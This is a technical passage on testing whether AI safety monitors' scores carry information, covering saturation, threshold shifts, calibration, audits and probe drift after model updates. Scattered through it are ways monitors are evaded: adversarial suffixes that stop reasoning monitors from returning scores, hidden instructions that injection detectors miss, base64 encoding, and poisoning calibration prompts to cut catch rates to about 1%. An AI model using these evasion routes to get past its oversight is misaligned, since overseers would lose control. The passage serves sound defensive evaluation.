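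Even a persistent inversion can vary too much in strength to be useful. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the token probabilities of three Qwen3.5 judges had AUROCs from 0.32 to 0.49, so reversing them would have given a weak signal or almost none. Before reversing a score, a deployer needs labelled flags from the same traffic, and has to keep collecting them for as long as the reversed score is in use.

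## How to test whether the scores carry information

Labelled flags from live traffic are the best evidence about a score, but they are expensive, and cheaper checks often find the fault first. A sensible order is:

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct scores, commonest score, raw against displayed scores | Logs | Saturation, rounding, missing scores |
| Seeded positives against matched harmless items | A few hundred test items | Whether the score ranks harm in this use |
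| Flags drawn at random within score bands | Several hundred labels | Whether the score ranks flags |
| Random audit of passes | Thousands of labels | Harm that the monitor misses |

### What the logs can show

The easiest check is to count how many distinct scores the monitor has given, which requires no labels. Pramod and colleagues describe a fault that this count exposes. They ran a Qwen model as a monitor with its default settings, which made it reason at length before answering. It hit its output limit before giving a score, and the software recorded each missing score as the lowest rating. The monitor raised no error, but its AUROC was 0.500, against 0.967 with the reasoning switched off. The number of distinct scores had dropped from 303 to 10.

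A monitor whose output token limit is too low can fail to score harmful inputs more often than harmless ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) varied this limit for reasoning models used as monitors. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens to score half of the harmless inputs but 117 to score half of the harmful ones, which carried an adversarial suffix. The suffix or the length of the inputs may explain the difference. With a limit of 80 tokens, this monitor would score most of the harmless inputs but fail to score most of the harmful ones.

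A test should count missing scores separately from genuine low scores. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) reports results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge of traces, which are records of an AI agent's actions. On one test set, the model never raised a false alarm, but it gave no usable verdict on 94% of the harmful traces and 46% of the harmless ones.

The next number to compute is the share of flagged items that have the most common score among flags. A large share means the score is saturated, as in the version of the running example where 98% of flags share one score. The calculation should exclude unflagged items because nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a good monitor should score most of it at the bottom of the scale.

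If the flagged items' scores cluster at a few values, the deployer can export the raw logits or log-probabilities for the same items and compare them with the dashboard scores. If there are thousands of distinct raw values but only a handful of displayed scores, the interface has rounded away the detail. If the raw values also cluster, the problem is in the model.

None of these checks can show that a score is informative, because a flat score takes many different values and would pass all of them.

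### What harmless traffic leaves out

The deployer can estimate the false-alarm rate well from unlabelled traffic, because harmful items are so rare that treating every item as harmless barely changes the estimate. In the running example, the monitor flags 2,090 of 100,100 requests, or 2.09%, which is close to the true false-alarm rate of 2.00%.

You can't compute an AUROC from benign traffic alone, however much you have, because the AUROC compares scores on harmful items with scores on benign ones. The logs would look identical whether harmful items would score higher, lower or the same.

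You can compute a *correctness* AUROC on harmless traffic, but it only measures whether the monitor is more confident in its passes than in its flags, as the covariance decomposition showed. You can't compute one among the flags alone, because every flag on harmless traffic is wrong.

### Seeded positives and matched harmless items

If the traffic contains no known harmful items, the deployer can insert some, called seeded positives, and check whether the monitor scores them higher than harmless items. The harmful and harmless items should come from the same use. For a monitor that watches a coding agent, the seeded positives should be harmful coding actions in the agent's usual format, and the harmless items should be ordinary coding actions on similar subjects.

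*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) measured the effect of testing a monitor on harmless items that differ from those it will see in use. Schwarz built probes for five language models from a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests. On other requests of the same kind, the probes' AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999. The main test used 70 pairs of similarly phrased requests on the same topic, one harmful and one for legitimate work. For instance, a request to analyse malware during an authorised investigation uses much of the same vocabulary as a request to adapt it for an attack. On these pairs, the AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860.

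The verdicts were worse than those figures suggest. With their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe for Llama blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Yet the probes blocked few prompts in XSTest, a standard set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A security company that tested a probe only on XSTest would not have learned that it would block most of the company's legitimate work.

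The requests were synthetic, and two of the five models had altered refusal behaviour. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies also lost accuracy on the pairs, so the problem isn't limited to probes. Probes that Schwarz trained directly on matched pairs recovered the distinction for all three models tested.

Matched pairs also allow a more sensitive measure than the AUROC. For each pair, subtract the harmless item's score from the harmful item's score to get a margin m. Then

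pair ranking = (pairs with m > 0 + ½ × pairs with m = 0) / all pairs

Pair ranking can be high even when no single threshold works for every topic, because differences between topics cancel out within each pair. Schwarz's probes had pair rankings of 0.829 to 0.929. Pramod and colleagues found a wider gap between pair ranking and performance at a single threshold, using pairs of transcripts that were identical until the agent either carried out the harmful step or refused. One of their monitors scored the harmful step above the refusal in 561 of 582 pairs and tied on the other 21, which gives a pair ranking of 0.982 when ties count as half. It still flagged 79% of the transcripts that ended in refusal, because of earlier messages that both versions shared.

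Seeds can also test how well the scores rank flags before anyone labels them. Suppose the deployer inserts 100 seeds and the monitor flags 90 of them. The deployer can compare the scores of those 90 with the scores of the day's 2,090 live flags, about 96% of which are false alarms. The few correct live flags pull the measured AUROC slightly towards 0.5, so a true value of 0.80 would come out as 0.79. This test relies on the seeds resembling real attacks, because blatant seeds may outscore the false alarms even if real attacks don't.

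### Why a high catch rate proves little

A monitor can do very well on seeded positives by flagging nearly everything. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) tested how well eight language models found reasoning errors in 237 solutions to hard physics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 94.5% of the solutions. It caught 97.2% of the faulty ones, the highest catch rate of the eight, but passed 7.8% of the sound ones. Its confidence that a solution contained an error had an AUROC of 0.473, slightly below chance. Anthropic's Fable 5 caught 72.6% of the faulty solutions but passed 96.1% of the sound ones and had an AUROC of 0.901.

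The same DeepSeek model behaved similarly when it judged agents' actions for harm instead of looking for physics errors. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, it caught 266 of 298 harmful traces on one test set but also flagged 201 of 266 harmless ones. Its flags had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so a flag barely changed the odds that a trace was harmful.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) shows that a judge can appear to catch faults it cannot see. The study planted faults in records of agents' work. For four types of fault, the judge received the same text as for the clean version of the run, but it still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type. Subtracting the flag rate on the clean versions, as the study recommends, leaves zero for all four types. A second judge that read the individual steps flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

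A test should also give the monitor only the information it will have in deployment. When Yeadon and colleagues told their monitors the correct final answers, average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of sound solutions passed) rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Most of this gain came from comparing final answers. The monitors showed no sign of getting better at finding errors in solutions that had reached the right answer.

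### Labelling flags by score band

If the quicker checks leave doubt, people have to label flags. The deployer can sort the flags by score, divide them into five bands of equal size and draw the same number at random from each. Reviewers should label the sampled flags without seeing the scores, so that a high score doesn't influence the label.

Comparing precision across score bands shows whether flags with higher scores are correct more often. With 465 labels, each band has 93. If the scores carry no information, each band should contain about four correct flags. But four out of 93 is compatible with a true precision from about 2% to 10%, so the comparison can detect only large differences.

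The correctness AUROC among flags uses all 465 labels at once. To find out whether it differs from 0.5 by more than luck would explain, the deployer can run a permutation test:

1. Compute the AUROC from the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the sampled flags, leave the scores in place, and compute the AUROC again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
4. Count how often a shuffled AUROC is at least as far from 0.5 as the real one.

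If fewer than 5% of shuffles give a result at least as far from chance as the real one, the score probably carries some information. The test also detects inverted scores because it counts distance both above and below chance.

### How many labels the test needs

In the running example, 4.3% of flags are right, so reviewers have to label about 465 flags to find 20 right ones. Let n1 be the number of right flags in the sample, n0 the number of wrong ones and N the total. The AUROC is the Mann–Whitney rank statistic divided by the number of right–wrong pairs. If the score is unrelated to correctness and there are no ties, its standard error is

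SE = √[(N + 1) / (12 × n1 × n0)] = √[466 / (12 × 20 × 445)] ≈ 0.066

If the scores carried no information, about 95% of such samples would give an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.63, so a measured value of 0.60 could reflect a weak signal or none.

A strong signal is much easier to detect. In the informative example from earlier, half of the correct flags scored above 0.9, but only one in twenty of the incorrect ones did. Even if the score only showed whether a flag was above or below 0.9, its AUROC would be about 0.73, more than three standard errors above 0.5.

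The number of right flags limits the precision of the test. Even with an unlimited supply of wrong flags, 20 right ones would leave a standard error of 0.065. The deployer would need about 68 right flags for an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.60. Finding that many would take nearly 1,600 labels, three quarters of a day's flags. The shortcut with 90 flagged seeds and 2,090 live flags has a standard error of about 0.031 and needs no labels, which is a good reason to put effort into making realistic seeds.

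Ties make the standard error smaller. If t is the number of sampled flags that share a particular score, the variance (the square of the standard error) has to be multiplied by

1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (N³ − N)

where the sum runs over every group of tied flags. Mild ties hardly matter. If the flags were spread evenly over ten scores, the standard error would fall by only half a percent. In the saturated example, about 456 of the 465 sampled flags would share the top score, and the standard error would fall to 0.016. This doesn't make the test more sensitive, because the AUROC also has less room to move. If the other nine flags all had lower scores and were all wrong, the AUROC would still be only 0.51. With so many ties, the permutation test is safer than the formula, since the shuffled data contain the same ties as the real data.

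### Why passes need a separate sample

Reviewers should label some passes as well as flags, because the harmful requests that the monitor missed are among the passes. This is much less efficient than labeling flags. Only 10 of the 98,010 passes in the running example are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. That result would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 294 missed requests a day and a catch rate of only 23%. Seeds give a far more precise estimate of the catch rate for the kinds of harm they represent. The sample of passes is useful mainly for finding kinds of harm that nobody thought to seed.

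Deployers should also analyse the samples of flags and passes separately, because a pooled correctness AUROC mostly compares right passes with wrong flags. On the running example's traffic, only 0.09% of the pairs compare one flag with another.

Pooling flags and passes can hide information in the scores, even when the sample is balanced. Suppose reviewers have labelled 50 right and 50 wrong flags, and the same numbers of passes. If the AUROC is 0.3 among flags, 0.7 among passes and 0.5 for pairs that mix the two, the pooled AUROC is 0.5. The scores would seem to carry no information, although wrong flags tend to score higher than right ones and right passes tend to score higher than wrong ones.

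Pooling can also hide differences between short and long transcripts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three language-model judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. If the monitor reads transcripts of very different lengths, its test results should be split by length too.

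### Late and selective labels in fraud detection

All these calculations assume that reviewers label a random sample, but the labels a business collects in its normal work rarely come from one. For example, *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system in which a classifier scores transactions and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards. Recent transactions on those cards get a label quickly. The rest get one only when a customer disputes a charge or when enough time has passed for the bank to assume they were genuine.

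The wait can be long. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured it on a real system, which had blocked only 1% of fraudulent cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days to block.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that delayed labels make an estimate out of date but do not bias it, unless the delay or the choice of labelled items depends on the model or on the true label. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the classifier's scores determine which cards the investigators check, so the quick labels over-represent high scores. The slow labels have a different fault, because a fraud that nobody reports is labelled "genuine", which makes the classifier's catch rate look better than it is.

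If a flag leads to an automatic block, the true labels of the flagged cases are missing. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) notes that a bank never learns the true label of a transaction it has classified as fraud, but eventually learns the labels of those it lets through. The same problem affects bail decisions, the example in *The Selective Labels Problem*, because a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants release.

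Safety monitors can lack feedback on both the requests they block and the ones they allow. A blocked request has no outcome to check, and when a harmful request gets through, there is often no one to notice it the way a cardholder notices a strange charge. Leong notes that labels for deployed safety classifiers usually don't arrive in real time, so a fall in accuracy may go unnoticed for days or weeks.

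### Random audits

The solution is to select some items for review at random, giving every item a known probability above zero. That probability may depend on the item's score.

Take the informative example again. The top 145 flags include 45 right ones, and the other 1,945 flags include another 45. Suppose reviewers read all of the top group and a random one in twenty of the rest. On average, they would label about 242 flags and find 47 right ones, an apparent precision of 19.5%. Counting each flag from the lower group twenty times removes the bias:

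(45 + 20 × 2.25) / (145 + 20 × 97.25) = 90 / 2,090 = 4.3%

The lottery makes the estimate noisier. It yields only about two correct flags in the lower group, and one more or one fewer changes the estimate by a whole percentage point.

Ameur and colleagues reduce this noise by adding a prediction for every item. For a monitor, let m be the predicted chance that an item is harmful, p its audit probability, R a variable that is 1 if a human audits it and 0 otherwise, and Y the human's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimated harmful share of n items is

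(1/n) Σ [m + (R / p)(Y − m)]

The audited items correct the errors in the predictions, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. The usual alternative is to measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every agent. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, this gave biases of up to 0.245 and didn't rank the agents correctly in any of 250 runs. Random audits kept the bias below 0.003.

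Auditors often check results as they come in and stop when the answer looks clear, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of 3,000 items and recomputed a 95% interval after each item. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the streams. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%. This method works only if the true value stays the same, so a deployer should start a new sequence after updating the monitor.

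Old audits can't guarantee current performance without a further assumption. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves this by showing that any record of past scores and labels is consistent with all of today's automated decisions being right and also with all of them being wrong.

Deng's method requires the organisation to state in advance how fast the error rate could rise. It multiplies that speed by the average age of the audited labels, adds the result to an upper confidence bound on the error rate, and allows automation only if the total is below the organisation's limit. In tests on fraud data with simulated audits, too little auditing delayed automation, and too much used up the reviewers' time that automation was meant to save.

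Getting reviewers to do random audits may be the hardest part. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that fraud investigators would ignore requests to check transactions that are probably genuine, because each check takes time away from a riskier one. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes this as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A deployer who wants valid estimates has to reserve time for random audits and keep it reserved when the queue is long.

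### Warnings of drift between audits

Unlabelled signals can help a deployer decide when to audit again. Leong's main detector compares the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions passes a limit. It detected 86.8% of artificial changes in traffic, after about 40 items on average. The changed traffic was mostly harmful and the reference traffic harmless, so the test measured sensitivity to a new mix of inputs, not to a loss of accuracy. On varied traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the detector. Such a detector is also of little use for a saturated score, which may not change when the traffic does.

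The deployer can also run a second classifier on the same traffic and track how often its verdicts differ from the monitor's. A rise in disagreement suggests that at least one of them is handling the traffic differently, but it doesn't show which one is right. Extra labels are useful on a sample of the disagreements, provided that the deployer records the sampling probabilities.

Leong tested disagreement against deliberate attacks, not gradual drift. A Llama Guard model exposed 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled the main classifier, but disagreement exposed only 1 attack in 50 when both models already classified the content as harmful. A second classifier may therefore reveal harm that the monitor missed, but if it agrees with nearly all the monitor's flags, it can't show which flags are wrong.

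## Why moving the threshold fails, and when it works

A deployer with too many false alarms usually tries raising the threshold first, because it takes a minute and needs no new model. Raising it helps only if correct flags tend to score higher than false alarms. Three versions of the running example show what happens when they don't. In each, the monitor starts with 2,090 flags, 90 of them correct.

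### One higher threshold, three scores

Suppose first that the score is saturated, so every flag scores 1.00. The deployer can keep all the flags or, by setting the threshold above 1.00, none of them. The false-alarm rate can therefore only be 2% or zero, and a team that can review 500 flags a day cannot set a threshold that produces 500.

Now suppose the score is flat. Half of the right flags and half of the wrong ones score 1.00, and the rest score 0.99. Raising the threshold to 1.00 halves the false alarms to 1,000, but it also halves the catches to 45. The monitor now misses 55 harmful requests a day instead of 10, and its precision is still 4.3%.

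If the score is inverted, raising the threshold makes the queue worse. For example, if 1,500 wrong flags and 30 right ones score 1.00, raising the threshold to 1.00 cuts precision to 2.0% and discards 560 flags that had a precision of 10.7%.

| | Right flags | Wrong flags | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 90 | 2,000 | 90% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
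| Saturated, threshold above 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | none |
| Flat, threshold at 1.00 | 45 | 1,000 | 45% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Inverted, threshold at 1.00 | 30 | 1,500 | 30% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| No score, a random quarter of flags dropped | 67.5 | 1,500 | 67.5% | 1.5% | 4.3% |

On a receiver operating characteristic plot, with the false-alarm rate first, the original threshold is the point (0.02, 0.90) and a threshold that flags nothing is (0, 0). The flat score adds the point (0.01, 0.45), which lies on the straight line between them. The line's slope is 45, which is the likelihood ratio of a flag.

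The deployer could reach any point on this line without a score by keeping each flag with probability k, which would give a catch rate of 0.90k and a false-alarm rate of 0.02k. Raising the threshold on a flat score is therefore equivalent to dropping flags at random. An informative score gives points above the line. In the earlier example of one, a threshold of 0.9 catches 45% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, where random dropping would catch 4.5%. The inverted score gives a point below the line.

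If a team has to cut its queue and its scores carry no information, it should choose which flags to review at random. Of 500 flags chosen this way, about 22 would be correct, and the sample would also serve as a random audit.

Whether lowering the threshold helps depends on how the monitor scores the requests it passes. Those scores can be informative even if the scores of flagged requests are not. If they are uninformative too, catching 5 of the 10 missed requests means flagging half of all passes, which adds 49,000 false alarms a day and raises the false-alarm rate to 51%.

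### What recalibration leaves unchanged

Deployers who find that flags at 0.99 are right only 4.3% of the time may try to recalibrate the score. A strictly increasing recalibration can't improve the ranking, because it leaves every pair of scores in the same order.

Rescaling the scores with a strictly increasing function h doesn't add operating points. A threshold of h(t) on the new score flags exactly the items that a threshold of t flagged on the old one. Temperature scaling is one example. If the deployer divides all logit gaps by 4 and leaves the threshold at 0.90, some flags disappear, but a threshold of 0.9998 on the original score would have removed the same ones.

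Isotonic regression, another common method, fits a step function that never decreases. It can map different scores to the same probability, which removes operating points. With enough labelled flags, it would give every flag in the flat example a probability of about 0.043. It would do the same in the inverted example, because it can't give a higher score a lower probability.

A well-calibrated score can still rank badly. *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) compared several network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in connection records. After recalibration, a detector called Kitsune had a calibration error of only 3.7%, but its AUROC was 0.608, not far above chance. For Santillana's own detector, removing the temperature scaling raised the calibration error on attack types from 5.0% to 9.8% but left the AUROC unchanged at 0.9834.

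*proxymate* (2026), a paper on when stand-in measurements support reliable conclusions, concludes that if a score ranks cases poorly, it needs to be replaced by retraining the model, giving it new input features or using a different model.

### Why the cost rule needs calibrated scores

A deployer can also derive a threshold from costs. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless item and c_FN the cost of passing a harmful one. For an item whose probability of being harmful is p, a flag costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average and a pass costs p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

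p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

In Santillana's example, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 0.091.

The rule is correct when the score is a real probability, but monitors often supply a number that only looks like one. All the flags in the flat example score at least 0.99, so the rule keeps them all, even though their real probability of being harmful is 0.043, below the threshold of 0.091. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 10, the flags cause 2,000 units a day through false alarms and prevent 900 units from misses.

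Calibrating the score fixes this mistake but doesn't make the threshold any more selective. Every flag now has a probability of 0.043, so the rule drops them all when a miss is as bad as ten false alarms and keeps them all when a miss is as bad as fifty. The switch comes at about 22 because there are about 22 false alarms per catch. If the deployer drops flags at random, the total harm from misses and false alarms changes linearly with the share dropped, so it is always best to drop all or none, except at exactly that ratio, where every share is equally good.

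### What a guaranteed false-alarm rate still allows

Some methods set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate provably stays below a chosen limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested two of them on monitors that check a language model's output while it is still being written. The simpler one, conformal risk control, can be stated in terms of harmless calibration items. If a threshold would flag k out of n such items, and the limit is ε, the method allows that threshold only when

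(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

and picks the most sensitive threshold that qualifies. With 1,000 items and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9. The false-alarm rate then stays within the limit on average over possible calibration sets. The second method replaces the left-hand side with an upper confidence bound, so that the limit holds for all but a small chosen fraction of calibration sets. Both need calibration data that are exchangeable with the deployed traffic, which roughly means drawn from the same source under the same conditions.

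Neither method guarantees that the monitor will catch anything. In the saturated example, about 20 of 1,000 harmless items would score 1.00, which is too many for a 1% limit on false alarms. The only threshold that meets the limit flags nothing, so the false-alarm rate and the catch rate are both zero. If the limit is on missed harm instead, and the score is also flat among the items the monitor passes, keeping misses to 5% results in the 51% false-alarm rate calculated above.

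The experiments by Schirmer and colleagues show how much the catch rate depends on the score. Both methods kept false alarms within their limits. A model trained for the detection task caught nearly all the harm in one dataset of harmful conversations, while Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, always caught less than 80% in another. In a test on mathematical reasoning, replacing a dedicated error detector's score with the token probabilities of the model that wrote the reasoning cut the catch rate from over 90% to around 50%, at a false-alarm limit of 30%.

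A threshold can also keep false alarms on harmless traffic at the intended rate but flag failed attacks more often than successful ones. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, studied a score that uses a language model's internal attention patterns to predict whether a prompt is harmful. They disguised 100 harmful requests with jailbreak wording, and 27 of them got a harmful reply from a Llama model. Among these 100 requests, the score tended to rank successful attacks below failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.220.

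The researchers then set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. It flagged 5.7% of them, and blocked 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway but only 14.8% of those that would have succeeded. Doubling the target to 10% raised the shares of attacks blocked to 80.8% and 29.6%. At the original threshold, the filter stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have for the same number of false alarms. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 27 successful attacks, and another model labelled them.

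The guarantee can fail when traffic changes. Santillana calibrated a malware detector to give a set of possible labels that would contain the right one 90% of the time. Over the next twelve test weeks, the label sets contained the right one 89.5% to 93.5% of the time. On a separate challenge set, made up almost entirely of malware from unknown families, the label sets contained the right one for only 27% of the malicious files.

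### The intrusion-detection sweep

Thresholds on confidence in the verdict have the same problem as thresholds on harmfulness. Santillana tested whether a detector could avoid mislabelling new kinds of attack by abstaining when its confidence was low. The detector, a small neural network called VX-One, assigns each network connection a probability of being normal traffic and a probability for each attack family in its training data. It abstains if the highest of these is below a threshold. For each attack family in two public datasets, Santillana trained the network without that family, then tested it on the missing family with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.99.

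On the first dataset, UNSW-NB15, the deployer can reduce wrong assignments by raising the threshold, in exchange for more abstentions. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector abstained on an average of 37.5% of the unseen attacks and assigned 55.0% to the wrong attack family. At 0.99, it abstained on 97.3% and misassigned 0.66%. These figures cover only the unseen attacks, so they don't show how much ordinary traffic a threshold of 0.99 would leave undecided.

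On the second dataset, CIC-IDS2017, no threshold was usable. At a threshold of 0.99, the detector abstained on only 17.8% of the unseen attacks. Of the labels it assigned to unseen attacks, 94.5% were "normal" and 5.5% were other attack families. For five of the seven families, the median confidence was at least 0.999, so even the strictest threshold would not catch most of the errors. Using the difference between the two highest probabilities didn't help, because that was saturated too.

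The averages for CIC-IDS2017 are rough because they give each family equal weight, though one family had a single test connection and another had five. One connection could move the average abstention rate by 14 percentage points. The larger families support the same conclusion. One of these is port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. When port scans were missing from training, the detector's separate attack score had an AUROC of 0.426 for 23,840 port scans against normal traffic, meaning it tended to rate them as slightly less suspicious than harmless connections.

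Both datasets went through the same design and threshold sweep, so finding a threshold that works on one kind of traffic is not evidence that any threshold will work on another. Similarly, no confidence threshold in the brain-MRI study met the 5% error limit for any model.

### A model update that moved only the threshold

In other cases, a monitor fails badly and a new threshold is the right fix. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that flag harmful prompts. A deployer sets the probe's threshold once, to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Later, the developer releases a new version of the language model, and the deployer keeps the same probe and threshold, so the probe runs on activations from a model it wasn't trained on.

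In 18 tests covering 16 public updates, the researchers trained each probe on the old version of a model and ran it unchanged on the new one. The largest change came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, which raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. On the running example's traffic, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 a day to more than 15,000. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and AUROC changed by no more than that in the other tests.

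If an update raises all scores by about the same amount, the false-alarm rate can rise fifteenfold while the ranking hardly changes. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of them sits 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score, including those of harmful prompts, by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking stays the same, but the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean and flags about 15% of harmless prompts. The catch rate at the old threshold also rises. In the Mistral test, it went from 39.6% to 79.1%.

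Real updates also changed how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim modelled each update using only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before and after it. They recorded their predictions for 63 tests beforehand. The predicted change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of the tests, compared with 73.0% for a model that included only the shift in the mean.

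The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Among nine later updates, mostly to models that were already instruction-tuned, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. A drop like that is more dangerous than a rise because nobody complains about it. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's catch rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.9776 to 0.9733. The two groups of tests also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference between them.

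The repair needs no new labels. The deployer runs 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets a new threshold that 1% of them reach. In all nine tests of the first group, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The catch rate was close to or above its old level in seven of the nine tests, but the repair doesn't always restore it. For the Mistral update, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the repair, compared with 39.6% before the update.

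The stored prompts have to be secure. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the new threshold is near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those become the top ten and push the threshold above the scores of all the harmless prompts. In the experiments, this cut the catch rate to between 0.6% and 1.7%.

Live traffic is a poor substitute for stored prompts when setting the threshold. Shire and Kim also tried keeping the flagged share of live traffic constant across the update. When the harmful share of that traffic rose from 1% to 5%, the extra attacks used up the fixed share of flags, and the catch rate fell to between 20% and 32%.

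### Updates that damage the ranking

Moving the threshold can't repair a monitor after every model update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two language models after several kinds of change. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, did little harm. After LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC and 13.75% ended below 0.70. Probes for private information were the most fragile. They lost at least 0.05 in 57% of all tests, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

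Shire and Kim applied Duan's AUROC criteria to their own 18 tests and found no damaged probes. They tested each probe at the model layer where it had worked best, while Duan combined results from six layers. The two studies also used different models and tasks. Shire and Kim don't explain why their results differ from Duan's. A deployer can't assume that an update is harmless and has to check both the ranking and the false-alarm rate.

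Moving the threshold can work when an update shifts every score by the same amount, because the items stay in order, but it fails when each score shifts by a different random amount, because the order is scrambled. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated the second kind of update by adding noise to the text representations that a toxicity classifier takes as input. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The noise was artificial, and the paper cautions that real updates may behave differently, but the result shows that a deployer who watches only average confidence could miss a complete loss of ranking ability.

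### Changed inputs

The traffic can change while the model stays the same, and the same two outcomes are possible. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for several prompt-injection detectors so that each flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested them on instructions hidden in emails and tables, such as an order to reply in code or in another language. Two of the detectors missed most of these attacks, for different reasons.

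| | Language-model judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | ProtectAI-v2 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions missed | 80.5% | 69.3% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 0.1% | 39.7% |
| AUROC | 0.909 | 0.424 |

Lowering the threshold would help the judge catch more attacks, even though its miss rate was higher than ProtectAI-v2's. The judge ranked attacks well above harmless documents, and its false-alarm rate was a tenth of what the deployer had allowed. ProtectAI-v2 flagged a larger share of harmless documents than of attacks, so its flags were weak evidence that a document was safe, and a new threshold wouldn't change that.

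Biswas emphasises that the detectors missed attacks with high confidence, giving them an average attack probability of 1% or less. For the three dedicated detectors, this follows largely from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, so every attack these detectors missed had to score below 0.028. Scores this low can still be used to rank items if the interface keeps enough decimal places.

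Luo and colleagues found that thresholds tend to fail before rankings do. When they moved their harmfulness classifier to a new collection of jailbreak prompts, its AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, and its F1 score at the old threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Using some labelled prompts to choose a new threshold raised F1 to 0.664, so about a quarter of the loss came from the threshold. An old threshold can do much worse when the harmless prompts change too. A threshold set on the original harmless prompts caught 3% of harmful prompts in the new collection, when 25% was possible.

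Moving the threshold could not help when the prompts were changed more heavily. When the researchers encoded both harmful and harmless prompts in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, the AUROC was 0.51, about the same as random guessing (0.5).

### How to tell a shifted score from an empty one

The test compares a new threshold's performance with chance. It requires seeded positives and known harmless items, both from the monitor's current use.

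1. Score both sets with the current monitor and record the false-alarm rate f and the catch rate s at the old threshold.
2. Use the harmless items to set a new threshold with the desired false-alarm rate g. If no threshold gives a rate near g, the score is saturated in that range.
3. Record the catch rate at the new threshold.
4. Compare it with the catch rate that random changes to the verdicts would give. If g is lower than f, this is s × g / f. If g is higher, it is s + (1 − s)(g − f) / (1 − f).

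In the Mistral update, dropping flags at random until the false-alarm rate was back at 1% would have cut the catch rate from 79.1% to about 5%. With the new threshold, the catch rate was 35.1%, so the score had shifted but was still informative.

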